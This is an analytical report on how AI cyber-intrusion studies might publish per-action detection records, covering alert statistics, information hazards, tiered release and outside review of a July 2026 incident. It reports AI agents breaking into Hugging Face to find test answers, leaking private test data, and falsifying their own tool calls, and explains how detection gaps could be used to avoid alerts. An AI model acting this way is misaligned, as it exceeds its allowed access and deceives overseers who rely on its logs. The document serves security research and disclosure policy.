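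The researchers should publish the product's version, the computers it covered, the mode of each rule, any exceptions, and whether a person or an AI agent was reading the alerts. They should also publish which logs they kept and for how long. In Wang and colleagues' main study, the full logs were enough to establish 97% of the actions, compared with 85% for logs from the computers alone and 37% for network logs alone. When they kept only the last few hours of each kind of log, the share was 65%. If a record shows no detection for an action, the logs may therefore have expired.

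Prinos and Brush point out that MITRE's public results omit the specific changes vendors make to improve their scores. Researchers who run their own range have no vendor to protect and could describe their changes in more detail, though they may have to withhold some settings for security reasons.

### The fields

The table lists the fields that a per-action record would need, next to MITRE's nearest equivalent.

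| Field | What it would hold | MITRE's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Run and action | The run's number, the action's number, and the earlier action that made it possible | Step and sub-step |
| Place | Computer, account and process | The attack procedure, which MITRE publishes separately |
| Times | When the action happened, when the product recorded it, when an alert appeared | The "delayed" modifier |
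| Result | Succeeded, failed by itself, blocked, or failed for an unknown reason | "Blocked" or "none", in protection tests |
| Technique | The label, the version of ATT&CK, and whether the people who checked it agreed | Technique, fixed before the test |
| Evidence rule | The log entries that would establish the action | Detection criteria |
| Telemetry | Yes or no, and the kind of log | Category and data source |
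| Alert | Yes or no, severity, the alert's number, and how many actions share it | Category, with the notification visible only in the screenshot |
| Block | Yes or no, and whether a chosen setting or the product's own automation caused it | "Blocked", in protection tests |
| Basis of the match | Process, connection, or only computer and time | None |
| Proof | A log extract or screenshot | Screenshot |

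In a record of an agent's run, a field for the basis of each match lets readers leave out the doubtful matches and see whether the result changes. MITRE doesn't need this field, because its testers know which action they just carried out.

An agent's action can result in any combination of telemetry, alerts and blocks, so the record gives each its own field. MITRE's single scale from "none" to "technique" suits a buyer who wants to know how well a product explained an attack. In an AI intrusion study, it matters more whether anyone would have received a warning.

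Each run also needs a record of the model, the configuration, the starting position, the reason the run ended, and the result of the check for cheating.

### An invented example

The two runs in this table are invented. They show what researchers can and can't learn from a finished record.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 40 | 10 |
| Actions with an alert | 4 | 4 |
| First alert | Action 30 | Action 2 |
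| How the run ended | The agent reached its goal | The defences blocked the agent |
| Alert rate | 10% | 40% |

Researchers could summarise these runs with three different figures, all of them correct.

The pooled alert rate is 8 ÷ 50, or 16%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen action raised an alert, which is useful to an engineer who wants to know how much of the agent's activity the rules cover. But run A supplies 40 of the 50 actions, so it has four times the weight of run B. The rate also depends on how the researchers count actions. If they counted ten silent actions in run A as one because the agent had put them in a single script, the rate would be 8 ÷ 41, or 20%.

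The mean of the two runs' rates is (10% + 40%) ÷ 2, or 25%. It estimates what share of an agent's actions will trigger alerts in a typical run. This is the better figure for comparing two models or two defences because it weights every run equally, regardless of length. Very short runs can distort it, since an agent blocked at its first action has a rate of 0% or 100%.

The share of runs with at least one alert is 2 ÷ 2, or 100%. It measures how often a SOC had any chance to respond. Two runs are weak evidence, because a defence that alerts in only 22% of runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of alerting in both.

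None of the three figures shows whether the first warning came at action 2 or action 30, which is the most important difference between the runs for a defender. In run B, the SOC had a warning almost immediately. In run A, the agent had done three-quarters of its work before the first alert and needed only ten more actions. A study should therefore also publish the position of the first alert in each run and the time between that alert and the agent reaching its goal, since ten actions could take an agent two minutes or two hours.

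### The chance of a silent run

A defender may also want to know how likely an agent is to finish without raising any alert. If each action has its own chance p of raising one, and the actions are independent of each other, the chance of a silent run of n actions is:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If every action has a 5% chance of raising an alert and the run has 32 actions, the chance that the run raises no alert is 0.95³², or about 19%. A defence that misses 95% of actions would therefore raise at least one alert in about 81% of runs. With 64 actions, the chance of no alert falls to about 4%. These figures are encouraging for defenders, but they rely on assumptions that an agent's run is unlikely to meet.

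The most serious problem is the assumption that detections are independent, which also weakens Outkin and colleagues' model. An agent tends to repeat a method that works, and the product will probably miss it each time. Suppose the 32 actions consist of four methods, each used eight times, and the product either always or never raises an alert for a given method. If it recognises each method with a probability of 5%, the average chance of an alert per action is still 5%, but the run has only four independent chances to trigger one. The chance of no alert during the run is then 0.95⁴, or about 81%, instead of the 19% expected if all 32 actions were independent.

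Actions also differ in how conspicuous they are, which has the opposite effect of making a silent run less likely than the average alert rate suggests. Suppose two of the 32 actions each have an 80% chance of raising an alert and the other 30 have none. The average is again 5%, but the chance of a silent run is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If a study publishes only an average alert rate, readers therefore can't calculate the chance of a silent run, which could be higher or lower than the average suggests.

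The third problem is that one alert can lead to others. A product may treat everything that follows a suspicious event as suspicious, and Defender XDR's automation responded more strongly on computers with old alerts. Whether a run stays silent depends only on what happens up to the first alert, so later alerts shouldn't count. In the invented example, the first alert came on the 30th action in run A and the second action in run B. That makes two alerts in 32 actions, a rate of 6%, compared with a pooled rate of 16%. For a new run of 32 actions, the formula gives a 13% chance of silence with the lower rate and 0.4% with the higher one.

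Agents can also change their behaviour when something goes wrong, so the chance of an alert at one action may depend on how the defences responded to the previous one. Running the agent repeatedly and counting the runs that raise no alert is safer, but it takes a lot of runs. If all 12 of 12 runs raised an alert, the true chance of a silent run could still be as high as about 22%.

Blocked runs cause a different error, in the alert rates for the later part of an attack. In the invented example, the two agents' first ten actions each raised four alerts in total, a rate of 20%. Run B was then blocked. Run A continued, and four of its remaining 30 actions raised alerts, a rate of 13%. The defences seem to get worse as the attack proceeds because the agent that set off more alerts is no longer counted. If run B had continued for 30 more actions at its earlier alert rate of 40%, it would have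 added 12 alerts, and the rate for the later actions would have been 16 ÷ 60, or 27%.

Researchers can avoid this by doing some runs with blocking switched off, as MITRE does in its detection tests, so that every agent can continue after an alert. They would also need runs with blocking on, to see whether and how agents change their approach when blocked. For those, the record should give the number of runs that reached each stage of the attack, such as "first computer under control". Stages are better than action numbers because one agent may reach the goal on its thirtieth action while another is still looking for a way in.

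## What a detailed record could give an attacker

A published per-action record shows both defenders and attackers which of an agent's actions raised no alert. How much attackers gain depends on what the record includes. A technique's name helps them little because ATT&CK is public, but a working command that exploits an unpatched flaw could let them into many networks.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper distinguishes several forms, and a detection record can pose at least three of them.

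Nick Bostrom's "Information Hazards" calls the risk from specific details a data hazard. Its example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and the equivalent in a detection record is the exact command. An idea can also be a hazard without the details if a capable reader can work them out. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough, so the news that two models had solved Zero Energy may have encouraged attackers even though it contained no commands.

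An attention hazard arises when somebody points to information that is already public. Attackers have many methods to choose from, and singling out the promising ones shortens their search. A record of the techniques that took an agent all the way to its goal would be much shorter than ATT&CK's list of what attackers do.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. If a study published every row of a record except one, attackers would know from the gap where to look.

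He does not ask how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Almost any useful publication about computer security, including MITRE's results, is an information hazard by his definition, so the definition can't settle whether to publish a record.

### Who gains more from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares what attackers and defenders gain from the same publication. It is about AI research but draws many of its examples from other fields.

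Published knowledge helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have had it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. For example, a published method for opening a certain lock is useless to someone who can't handle the tools, and a master locksmith could have worked it out alone, but it helps someone whose skill is in between.

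Defenders gain from publication if a remedy exists and can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, since a vendor can often write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method that a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building.

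Vendors can fix some missed detections quickly. If a product recorded an action but had no rule for it, the vendor can write one and send it to every customer. But some actions, such as collecting email, look like ordinary work, and publishing those misses gives attackers weaknesses that defenders can't close quickly.

Attackers can also easily use knowledge about detection to avoid it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, an AI model built to write fake news so that its developers could learn to recognise it. When the developers removed the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker who knows which actions raise alerts can similarly remove them from a plan.

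Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. This applies only in part to intrusion studies, because their main concern is misuse that exploits social habits, which can't be fixed with a software patch. For example, criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice by imitating a chief executive on the telephone. Intrusions exploit computers, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider easier to repair. But they also mention that computer security depends on people when it relies on passwords, and the attackers in *Synthetic APTs* got a long way because nobody had changed the default passwords.

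Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what decision the whole field should make. They reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that publishing does no harm because somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Attackers would learn little from one detection record from one range, but if every intrusion study published one, they could build a database of the actions each product misses.

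### The record field by field

In one invented row, an agent on a company network opens a folder it should not have had access to, finds a password in a file and copies the password.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Credentials in files |
| Command | The exact text that the agent entered |
| Flaw used | An error in the file server's software, unknown to its maker, that let the agent open the folder |
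| Detection outcome | A named product, with its version and settings: telemetry, no alert |
| Transcript | The agent's instructions, its comments before and after the command, and the password |

The technique label by itself gives an attacker almost nothing, since intruders already know that people leave passwords in files. A sequence of labels with results is more useful because it shows a route that worked, but the attacker still has to know how to carry out each step. Defenders can use the labels to see which kinds of behaviour their products handle badly, so publishing this field helps them considerably at little risk.

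Publishing the command saves a reader much of the work of repeating the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that code helps less capable readers most, because experts can rebuild it from a good description. But defenders need the command too. The same technique can leave different traces, as the archiving of stolen files did in MITRE's tests, so a defender who knows only the technique's name can't tell whether a new rule would catch what the agent did.

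*Mako* (2026) describes an AI agent that breaks into web applications. Its developers had planned to release the method, the tools and the steps of each attack, but changed their minds after the agent solved all 104 challenges in a test suite, often with a single decisive action. They published the method and a full description of their safeguards, and withheld the attack code, the steps for each target and the tools' source code. This was a sensible choice, but calling a tool too dangerous to release also advertises it, and readers can't check the claim without the withheld parts.

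#### Flaws that the maker does not know about

An undisclosed flaw is the most dangerous entry in the row until it is fixed. Even if the record doesn't describe the flaw, the command and the name of the target may be enough for attackers to find it.

The best recent evidence on publishing flaws comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, in April 2026. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published relative to the others. The share that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points from an earlier rate of 1.4%, while the number exploited did not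 change.

These two results are consistent. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, the share is 1.4%. If the firms publish 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share is 0.56%. So attackers do not seem to have used the additional flaws, but the lower share does not mean there were fewer attacks.

The firms in this study also maintain the software, so whoever published a flaw could usually fix it, whereas researchers who publish an agent's run often can't. Mosk cites a study of flaws that attackers were already using before the vendor had a fix. Vendors took a median of nine days to supply one after the attack came to light. The mean was 34 days because some fixes took far longer than usual, and a fixed waiting period that suits a typical flaw would be too short for these. Mosk also couldn't see whether customers had installed the fixes.

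A repair may also be incomplete. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair software in five non-public environments. In 92 of the 524 test intervals in which a defender's changes had stopped the original attack, another attack succeeded. That rate, 18%, is rough because the intervals overlap, and some of them cover unfinished work. Still, a record published after the repair can show attackers which part of the program to examine again.

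#### What a named product missed

The detection outcome helps an attacker choose between methods. Suppose an attack takes five steps, the attacker knows three methods for each, and the victim's security product raises no alert for only one of the three. An attacker who chooses at random has a (1/3)⁵ chance, or about 0.4%, of completing all five steps without an alert. An attacker with the record can choose the undetected method each time.

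The advantage is smaller on another company's network, where the settings differ. If each silent method has an 80% chance of staying silent there, and the chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of completing all five steps unnoticed. That is still 80 times the chance from choosing methods at random. But a new rule for just one of the five methods would make the same attacker raise an alert. An outdated record can mislead an attacker, so it matters a great deal whether vendors see the record before everyone else.

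Well-funded groups can buy a product and test their methods on it in private, so published detection results would be most useful to attackers who know several methods but can't afford to do this. Publishing the product's settings would add to the risk, because a list of exceptions shows what the product doesn't check, and other companies may have made the same exceptions. But defenders can't interpret a missed detection without knowing the settings.

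#### What the transcript adds

A transcript contains all of this and the instructions researchers gave the agent. According to Zorz, AISI believes that better scaffolding, the software and instructions around a model, could have improved results on Zero Energy. Good scaffolding takes work to develop, so publishing it would give the next user a head start. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so its transcripts may include help with attacks that the public versions would refuse to give.

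Transcripts can also spoil future tests. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so a model that has seen a published transcript of a successful run may score well on the same range from memory. Heldt and colleagues used private environments because public tests can expose agents to earlier advisories, attacks and repairs, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent is capable or has seen the answer. They also withheld their test inputs and detailed scoring rules. Publishing full transcripts of the successful runs on Zero Energy could make the range useless for testing later models.

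Test answers that are kept private can still leak. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to a test. According to Heldt and colleagues, the agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

### The dispute over attack tools

Security researchers have argued for years about a similar question, whether to freely release programs that imitate attackers. Testers use these offensive security tools to probe their clients' defences, and criminals use them to break in. In Miessler's *Comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*, the researcher Amit Serper argues that without public tools, attackers would build their own, which defenders would not know about. Andrew Thompson accepts that the tools serve security but objects to releasing them to everyone on the internet.

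Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, wrote that there was very little evidence for either view. To gather some, Litvak, who worked for the security company Intezer, turned the code of 80 public projects into patterns and searched for them in a database of malware from known attackers. He then added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he found users at every level of skill, from groups that pasted in code they barely understood to government agencies. Attackers most often adopted tools for remote control and for hiding code in another program's memory.

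A newer count, in Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), covers control servers, the computers from which intruders direct their programs. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for testers, accounted for more than half of the control servers linked to offensive security tools in 2025, and Metasploit, which is free, accounted for more than a tenth. The company believes most of the tools it tracks have both legitimate and malicious users, so some of these servers probably belonged to testers.

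Cobalt Strike's share was about two-thirds in 2024. Recorded Future attributes the fall partly to a slight drop in detections of the product and partly to its own decision to track more tools. It says the product is popular partly because its source code leaked long ago. The most common tool in this count is a commercial product, which suggests that charging for a tool does not permanently keep it from attackers.

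These counts show that attackers use public tools, but not how many intrusions would have failed without them. Estimating that would require knowing what the attackers would have done instead. Litvak told The Daily Swig that nobody had hard data on the benefits either. He doubted the value of releasing the large remote-control frameworks because they contain everything an intruder needs.

That doubt is relevant to detection records because it separates complete tools from knowledge about methods. A record that includes commands and the agent's own code is fairly close to a tool. An attacker would have to do much more work to use a list of techniques that shows only whether each one triggered an alert.

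Public tools can also help defenders, who can use Litvak's patterns to recognise malware that contains public code. Intezer used one of these patterns to find nearly undetected programs belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. But common tools also hide who is using them. The hacking group Turla began its attacks with Metasploit because so many people use it that the traces would not identify Turla if an attack failed.

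### How far MITRE's example supports openness

MITRE has published detailed records for years, and it names each vendor whose product had no data on a sub-step. A MITRE centre also publishes the attack procedures, which let Shen and colleagues rebuild the attacks. An attacker can look up how the testers performed a sub-step and which products recorded nothing.

The benefits of publication are easier to document than the harm. Shen and colleagues found techniques that the whole industry handled badly, and Outkin and colleagues replaced expert guesses with counts. Litvak could find reused tools because their code was still in the malware. An attacker who reads a results table and switches to a quieter method leaves no such trace, and the intrusion looks the same as one by somebody who found the method independently. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that publication is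 safe.

Vendors' behaviour gives a little indirect evidence. They have the most to lose if attackers study the gaps in their products, and many left the programme. But Clancy, Forrester and Trifiletti all explained the departures without mentioning attackers who read the results, though vendors might not want to mention that concern.

MITRE builds its evaluation scenarios from public reports about known attackers, so most attackers who could use the methods can already find them. But the AI agents tested on Zero Energy devised new techniques, and publishing those would give attackers information that no public report contained.

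MITRE also gives the least detail about the sub-steps that would interest an attacker most, those marked "none", because it does not explain that result. A per-action record for an agent would also give the settings, the evidence rule and the logs that were available. Defenders need these details to fix the gap, and an attacker could use them to judge whether another company is likely to have the same gap.

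Vendors choose to enter MITRE's evaluations and can prepare for them. A research team could install a product on its test range and publish the gaps it finds without involving the vendor. An unprepared product would probably have more gaps, but many of them should be easier to close than those that remain after months of preparation, so it is more important that the vendor sees the results before they are published.

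However, much of what agents do is already documented. The 14 techniques that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list all have entries in ATT&CK, as do the password guessing and network scanning that gave away the attackers in *Synthetic APTs*. MITRE's example supports publishing detection results for actions like these, but gives little support for publishing a new method together with the name of the product that missed it.

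### The complaint that Anthropic published too little

In November 2025 critics accused Anthropic of giving defenders too little detail about a cyber espionage operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the operation, which the company had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the group manipulated Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations, and Anthropic said the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work independently.

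The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, such as malicious addresses, for defenders to search for in their own logs. He also said the techniques it described were all off-the-shelf, CyberScoop reports. A critic quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* thought Anthropic had spent the whole piece on how its AI could help intruders. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report a marketing stunt, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

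Anthropic did not answer requests for technical information from the news site BleepingComputer, according to Digit Patrox. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic's report partly answers them, since it describes attackers who relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, not custom malware. Searching for traces of those tools would also turn up legitimate testers, so a list of indicators might have helped defenders less than the critics hoped. SC Media notes that the attribution lacked supporting detail, but that the two-month delay before publication may have had legitimate causes, such as coordination with the victims.

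Indicators are among the safest details to publish. They help defenders find a particular intruder and are of little use to other attackers. The intruder can change addresses after publication, but this takes effort, and the old ones remain useful for finding past break-ins. An investigation or the victims' privacy may justify a delay, but neither justifies withholding indicators permanently.

The critics also could not check the claim of 80 to 90%, because any such share depends on what counts as one action. A list that left out the commands but marked each action as the AI's or a person's would have let outsiders test the claim and given attackers very little.

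According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the way of working that the company documented in November 2025 has since spread, and an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Defenders who recognise intruders by their skill or habits would then need more evidence from the intruders' actions.

### Agents that rebuild an attack from a description

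Withholding commands protects people only if attackers would find it hard to work them out, and AI agents are making that easier. *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026) introduces ALOHA, an agent that the US government laboratory built on Anthropic's Claude. A defender gives ALOHA a written description of an attack. The agent works out the steps, carries them out in an isolated copy of the target system using Caldera, MITRE's free software for emulating attacks, and corrects its own errors. The defender can then strengthen the system and run the attack again.

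In a simulated attack on a water treatment plant, ALOHA handled more than 100 steps in three hours. PNNL says rebuilding such an attack would typically take weeks. Kristopher Willis, who works on the project, gave another example in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. The leaked manual of the criminals behind the Conti ransomware runs 30 to 40 pages. Turning it into working steps once took a person 20 to 30 days, and ALOHA did it in about an hour.

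ALOHA coped with wrong commands in the English translation of the manual. In another test, a tool the researchers had built for it failed, and Claude reached the same goal by a different known method. Missing or faulty details used to stop less skilled readers, but an agent may be able to supply the right ones. A record that lists the techniques in order, with their targets and results, is roughly the kind of description ALOHA starts from.

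PNNL's figures don't show that a beginner could do the same. They come from the laboratory's own experts, who built the tools, had a copy of the target to practise on and could tell whether the attack worked. An intruder also has to get into a real network, which may differ from the one in the description. The laboratory has not released ALOHA. ALOHA's lead developer, Loc Truong, hopes to make it open source, while Willis is more cautious.

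The same ability helps defenders. A small company that could never have paid specialists to rebuild an attack could give a published record to such an agent and test its own network. PNNL points out that companies have little incentive to share the details of an attack they spent a lot to rebuild. Lower costs should make them more willing to share. Records without commands would become more useful to defenders as well as to attackers.

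IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* extends the argument to AI models trained on the published research. It is an opinion piece by Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's attack simulation team, and it offers no measurements. Less skilled attackers once had to study a technique, build a lab and fix their mistakes, which gave defenders time to prepare. Fussell thinks AI models are removing much of that delay, and he expects researchers to share their newest methods only in private groups. One gain he expects is that attack methods will stay effective for longer, but this would benefit professional testers more than defenders outside the groups, who would not know what to look for.

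In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, such agents extend the Goldilocks zone to people with less skill. They also shrink it, because an attacker whose agent can find a method unaided doesn't need a published record of it. According to Zorz, Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models, which anyone can download, to match Astra's abilities in 2027, because they lag the leading models by four to six months. The methods in a record from 2026 may therefore be worth protecting for months rather than years. Detection outcomes are different, because even a capable agent can't learn what a particular product misses without testing it or reading somebody else's results.

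## Ways to publish part of the record

Researchers can publish more than a score without publishing the whole record. In a tiered release, they give different readers different amounts of detail. For example, a vendor might see exactly which action its product missed, while the public sees only how many actions raised no alert. The table lists six options, which researchers can combine.

| Option | Who sees what | When |
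|---|---|---|
| Counts per technique | Everyone sees how many actions used a technique and how many of those raised an alert | With the study |
| Redacted rows | Everyone sees one row per action, without the command, the flaw or the settings | With the study |
| Unnamed products | Everyone sees the results, under labels such as "product A" | With the study |
| Delay until a fix | The vendor sees the full row first, and everyone else sees it later | Once customers can install the fix |
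| Vetted access | People whose identity and purpose the researchers have checked see the full logs | On request |
| Outside verification | Independent reviewers see the full logs, and everyone sees their summary | Before the study appears, or with it |

### One row at three levels of detail

Suppose an agent attacks a company network in 12 runs. In the seventh run it finds a password in a shared folder, and the security product records this without raising an alert. The table shows this invented result at three levels of detail.

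| Field | Counts | Redacted row | Full row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and action | Not shown | Run 7, action 23 of 41 | Run 7, action 23 of 41 |
| Time | Not shown | 3 hours 12 minutes after the start | Exact times of the action and the log entry |
| Technique | Credentials in files: 18 actions in 12 runs | Credentials in files | Credentials in files |
| Command and flaw | Not shown | Not shown | The exact text, and the software error that opened the folder |
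| Product | Not shown | Product A | Name, version and settings |
| Detection | 5 of the 18 actions raised an alert | Telemetry, no alert | Telemetry, no alert, with the log extract |
| Basis of the match | Not shown | Process | Process, with its number and the program that started it |

Each level allows different analyses:

| Analysis | Counts | Redacted rows | Full rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert rate for each technique | Yes | Yes | Yes |
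| Share of runs with no alert | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time between the first alert and the goal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recalculating without the doubtful matches | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing named products | No | No | Yes |
| Checking whether a technique label is right | No | No | Yes |
| Writing and testing a new detection rule | No | No | Yes |

The counts give an alert rate of 5 ÷ 18, or 28%, for this technique. All five alerts may have come from one run, in which case the agent used the technique without triggering an alert in every other run where it tried it, or they may have come from five different runs. Defenders would want to know which, and they can find out from the redacted rows.

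Readers can calculate most of the statistics from redacted rows, because they need only the order and time of the actions and a yes or no for each kind of detection. They can't check the researchers' judgement, because a label saying that the agent was looking for passwords isn't enough to confirm that it was. An independent reviewer with the full rows could check a random sample and publish the share of wrong labels, so that readers could judge how far to trust the rest.

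Researchers should remove the same fields from every row, including the harmless ones, so that a gap doesn't reveal which row is sensitive. If a study hides the count for one technique but publishes the other counts and the total, anyone can find the missing count by subtraction. If only one action in the study used a technique, the count for that technique is as detailed as the redacted row. Researchers could merge such rare techniques into their broader tactic.

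Withholding a product's name may not keep it anonymous. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether AI agents can rebuild biological design tools. It leaves one tool unnamed for commercial reasons and omits the tool's publication date so that nobody can identify it that way, but it describes what the tool does, and a specialist may well recognise it. The anonymity also makes the results harder to check, because the study compares the agents' versions with scores published by the tool's makers, and readers who don't know the tool can't look those scores up.

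Security products would be at least as easy to recognise, because each product's alerts have their own wording and severity scale. To keep a product anonymous, researchers would have to remove the alert text, which defenders need to judge how useful the alerts were. Customers of "product A" also wouldn't know the result concerns them, so the researchers would have to tell the vendor privately and rely on it to act.

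### Waiting for a fix

Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra illustrates the interim stage, before a vendor has fixed a flaw. The model found previously unknown flaws in real products, and Irregular described three of them in general terms while it reported them to the affected parties. One is in a widely used open-source database system, one in a common browser's JavaScript engine, and one in the software of a modern mobile phone.

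For each flaw, Irregular gives the kind of product, what the model could do with the flaw, and conditions that affect how serious it is. The browser was tested with a protective layer called the content sandbox switched off, so an attacker would need another flaw to take over the browser in its normal configuration. A reader can judge the model's ability from this without learning how to repeat the attack. The descriptions still narrow an attacker's search a little, because the number of widely used open-source databases is limited and Irregular says the database flaw affects several release lines. It publishes success rates for each set of tests but no record of what any defences detected.

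A vendor can name the flaw once it has a fix. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, a server that fetches software for other computers. Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, noted on 28 July that the product had been confirmed as JFrog's Artifactory and that the release notes for a new version listed eight flaws. Customers could then see what to update, about two weeks after the intrusion ended.

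A missed detection may never have a fix in this sense if the action, like email collection, looks like ordinary work. If researchers promised to publish only after a fix, the most persistent gaps would never be published. They could instead publish the row after a fix or at a set deadline, whichever comes first. People who report software flaws often do this, commonly with a 90-day deadline. If nobody can close a gap by then, the researchers could publish the redacted row without the command.

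### Showing the evidence to selected readers

SE Labs has built a waiting period into PIVOT. Its testers planned to finish in October 2026, and analysts from Gartner and Forrester can examine the evidence before the results appear in January. According to Poireault, SE Labs says this early disclosure also helps vendors find gaps in their products. Vendors would have up to about three months to close them before attackers could read the results.

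Edwards says he doesn't want security leaders to have to take SE Labs' conclusions on trust. The analysts' involvement should help, but readers will still have to trust that the analysts looked closely. It would be useful if Gartner and Forrester published how many results they checked and how many they disagreed with.

Vetted access could reach more people than two market research firms. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose several levels of access to tools that criminals could misuse. They argue that controlling access makes misuse less likely and lets someone oversee how people use the tools. The same applies to logs. If researchers let approved readers search the logs on the researchers' own computers, instead of sending out files they can't track, they can see who searched for what and revoke access for anyone who searches only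 for one product's missed detections.

Vetting also excludes people, probably including some who should have access. A large bank's security team can easily prove its identity and purpose, but a student with a good idea for a detection rule may not be able to, nor may an analyst at a small company in a country where the researchers have no contacts.

### The outside review of the Hugging Face intrusion

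METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI let outsiders examine the logs of the July 2026 intrusion. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts that included the models' reasoning. They also received 1.2 million entries from the cache that the agents had used as an unauthorised message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

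In return, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 of the more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning in the private version. The reviewers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They state on the first page that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Any study could include such a statement, which is much better than leaving readers to guess what is missing.

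Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR's review ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own account to 37. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, complains that OpenAI's account, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. METR published more of the evidence than OpenAI did, even though OpenAI could edit METR's report.

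#### Checking that the logs were complete

OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

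OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen with a simpler and broader search. When the reviewers repeated their check, they found an author for 99 of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had written them. A reviewer of an AI intrusion study could similarly pick random alerts from the defences' logs and check that each one appears in the record.

On the third visit, with the fuller set, the reviewers also learned that some agents had falsified their own tool calls. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, show one command where the agent had run another. The cases they found were all small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A detection record based on those transcripts would pair the defences' logs with actions that never took place. Only an independent recorder on each computer would show which commands had run.

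The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it could not reconstruct those times in the time available, so the reviewers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Researchers who want to publish detection times can avoid this problem by saving the time of every action during the run.

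#### What the review left out

The review contains little about detection because none of the seven questions OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on concerned how well the safeguards had worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argues that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thinks one of those safeguards, the cyber classifiers, would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this. OpenAI (2026) says it also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done on both companies' networks. An outsider could test the claim about guardrails by running them over the 1,300 transcripts and publishing the first action they flagged in each.

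A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted reviewers to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, but it admits that the possibility of discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and the admission is also a good argument for reviewers whose access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

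According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation of an incident like this one could take weeks or months, but a narrower first report could give the public the basic facts sooner.

#### What the victim published

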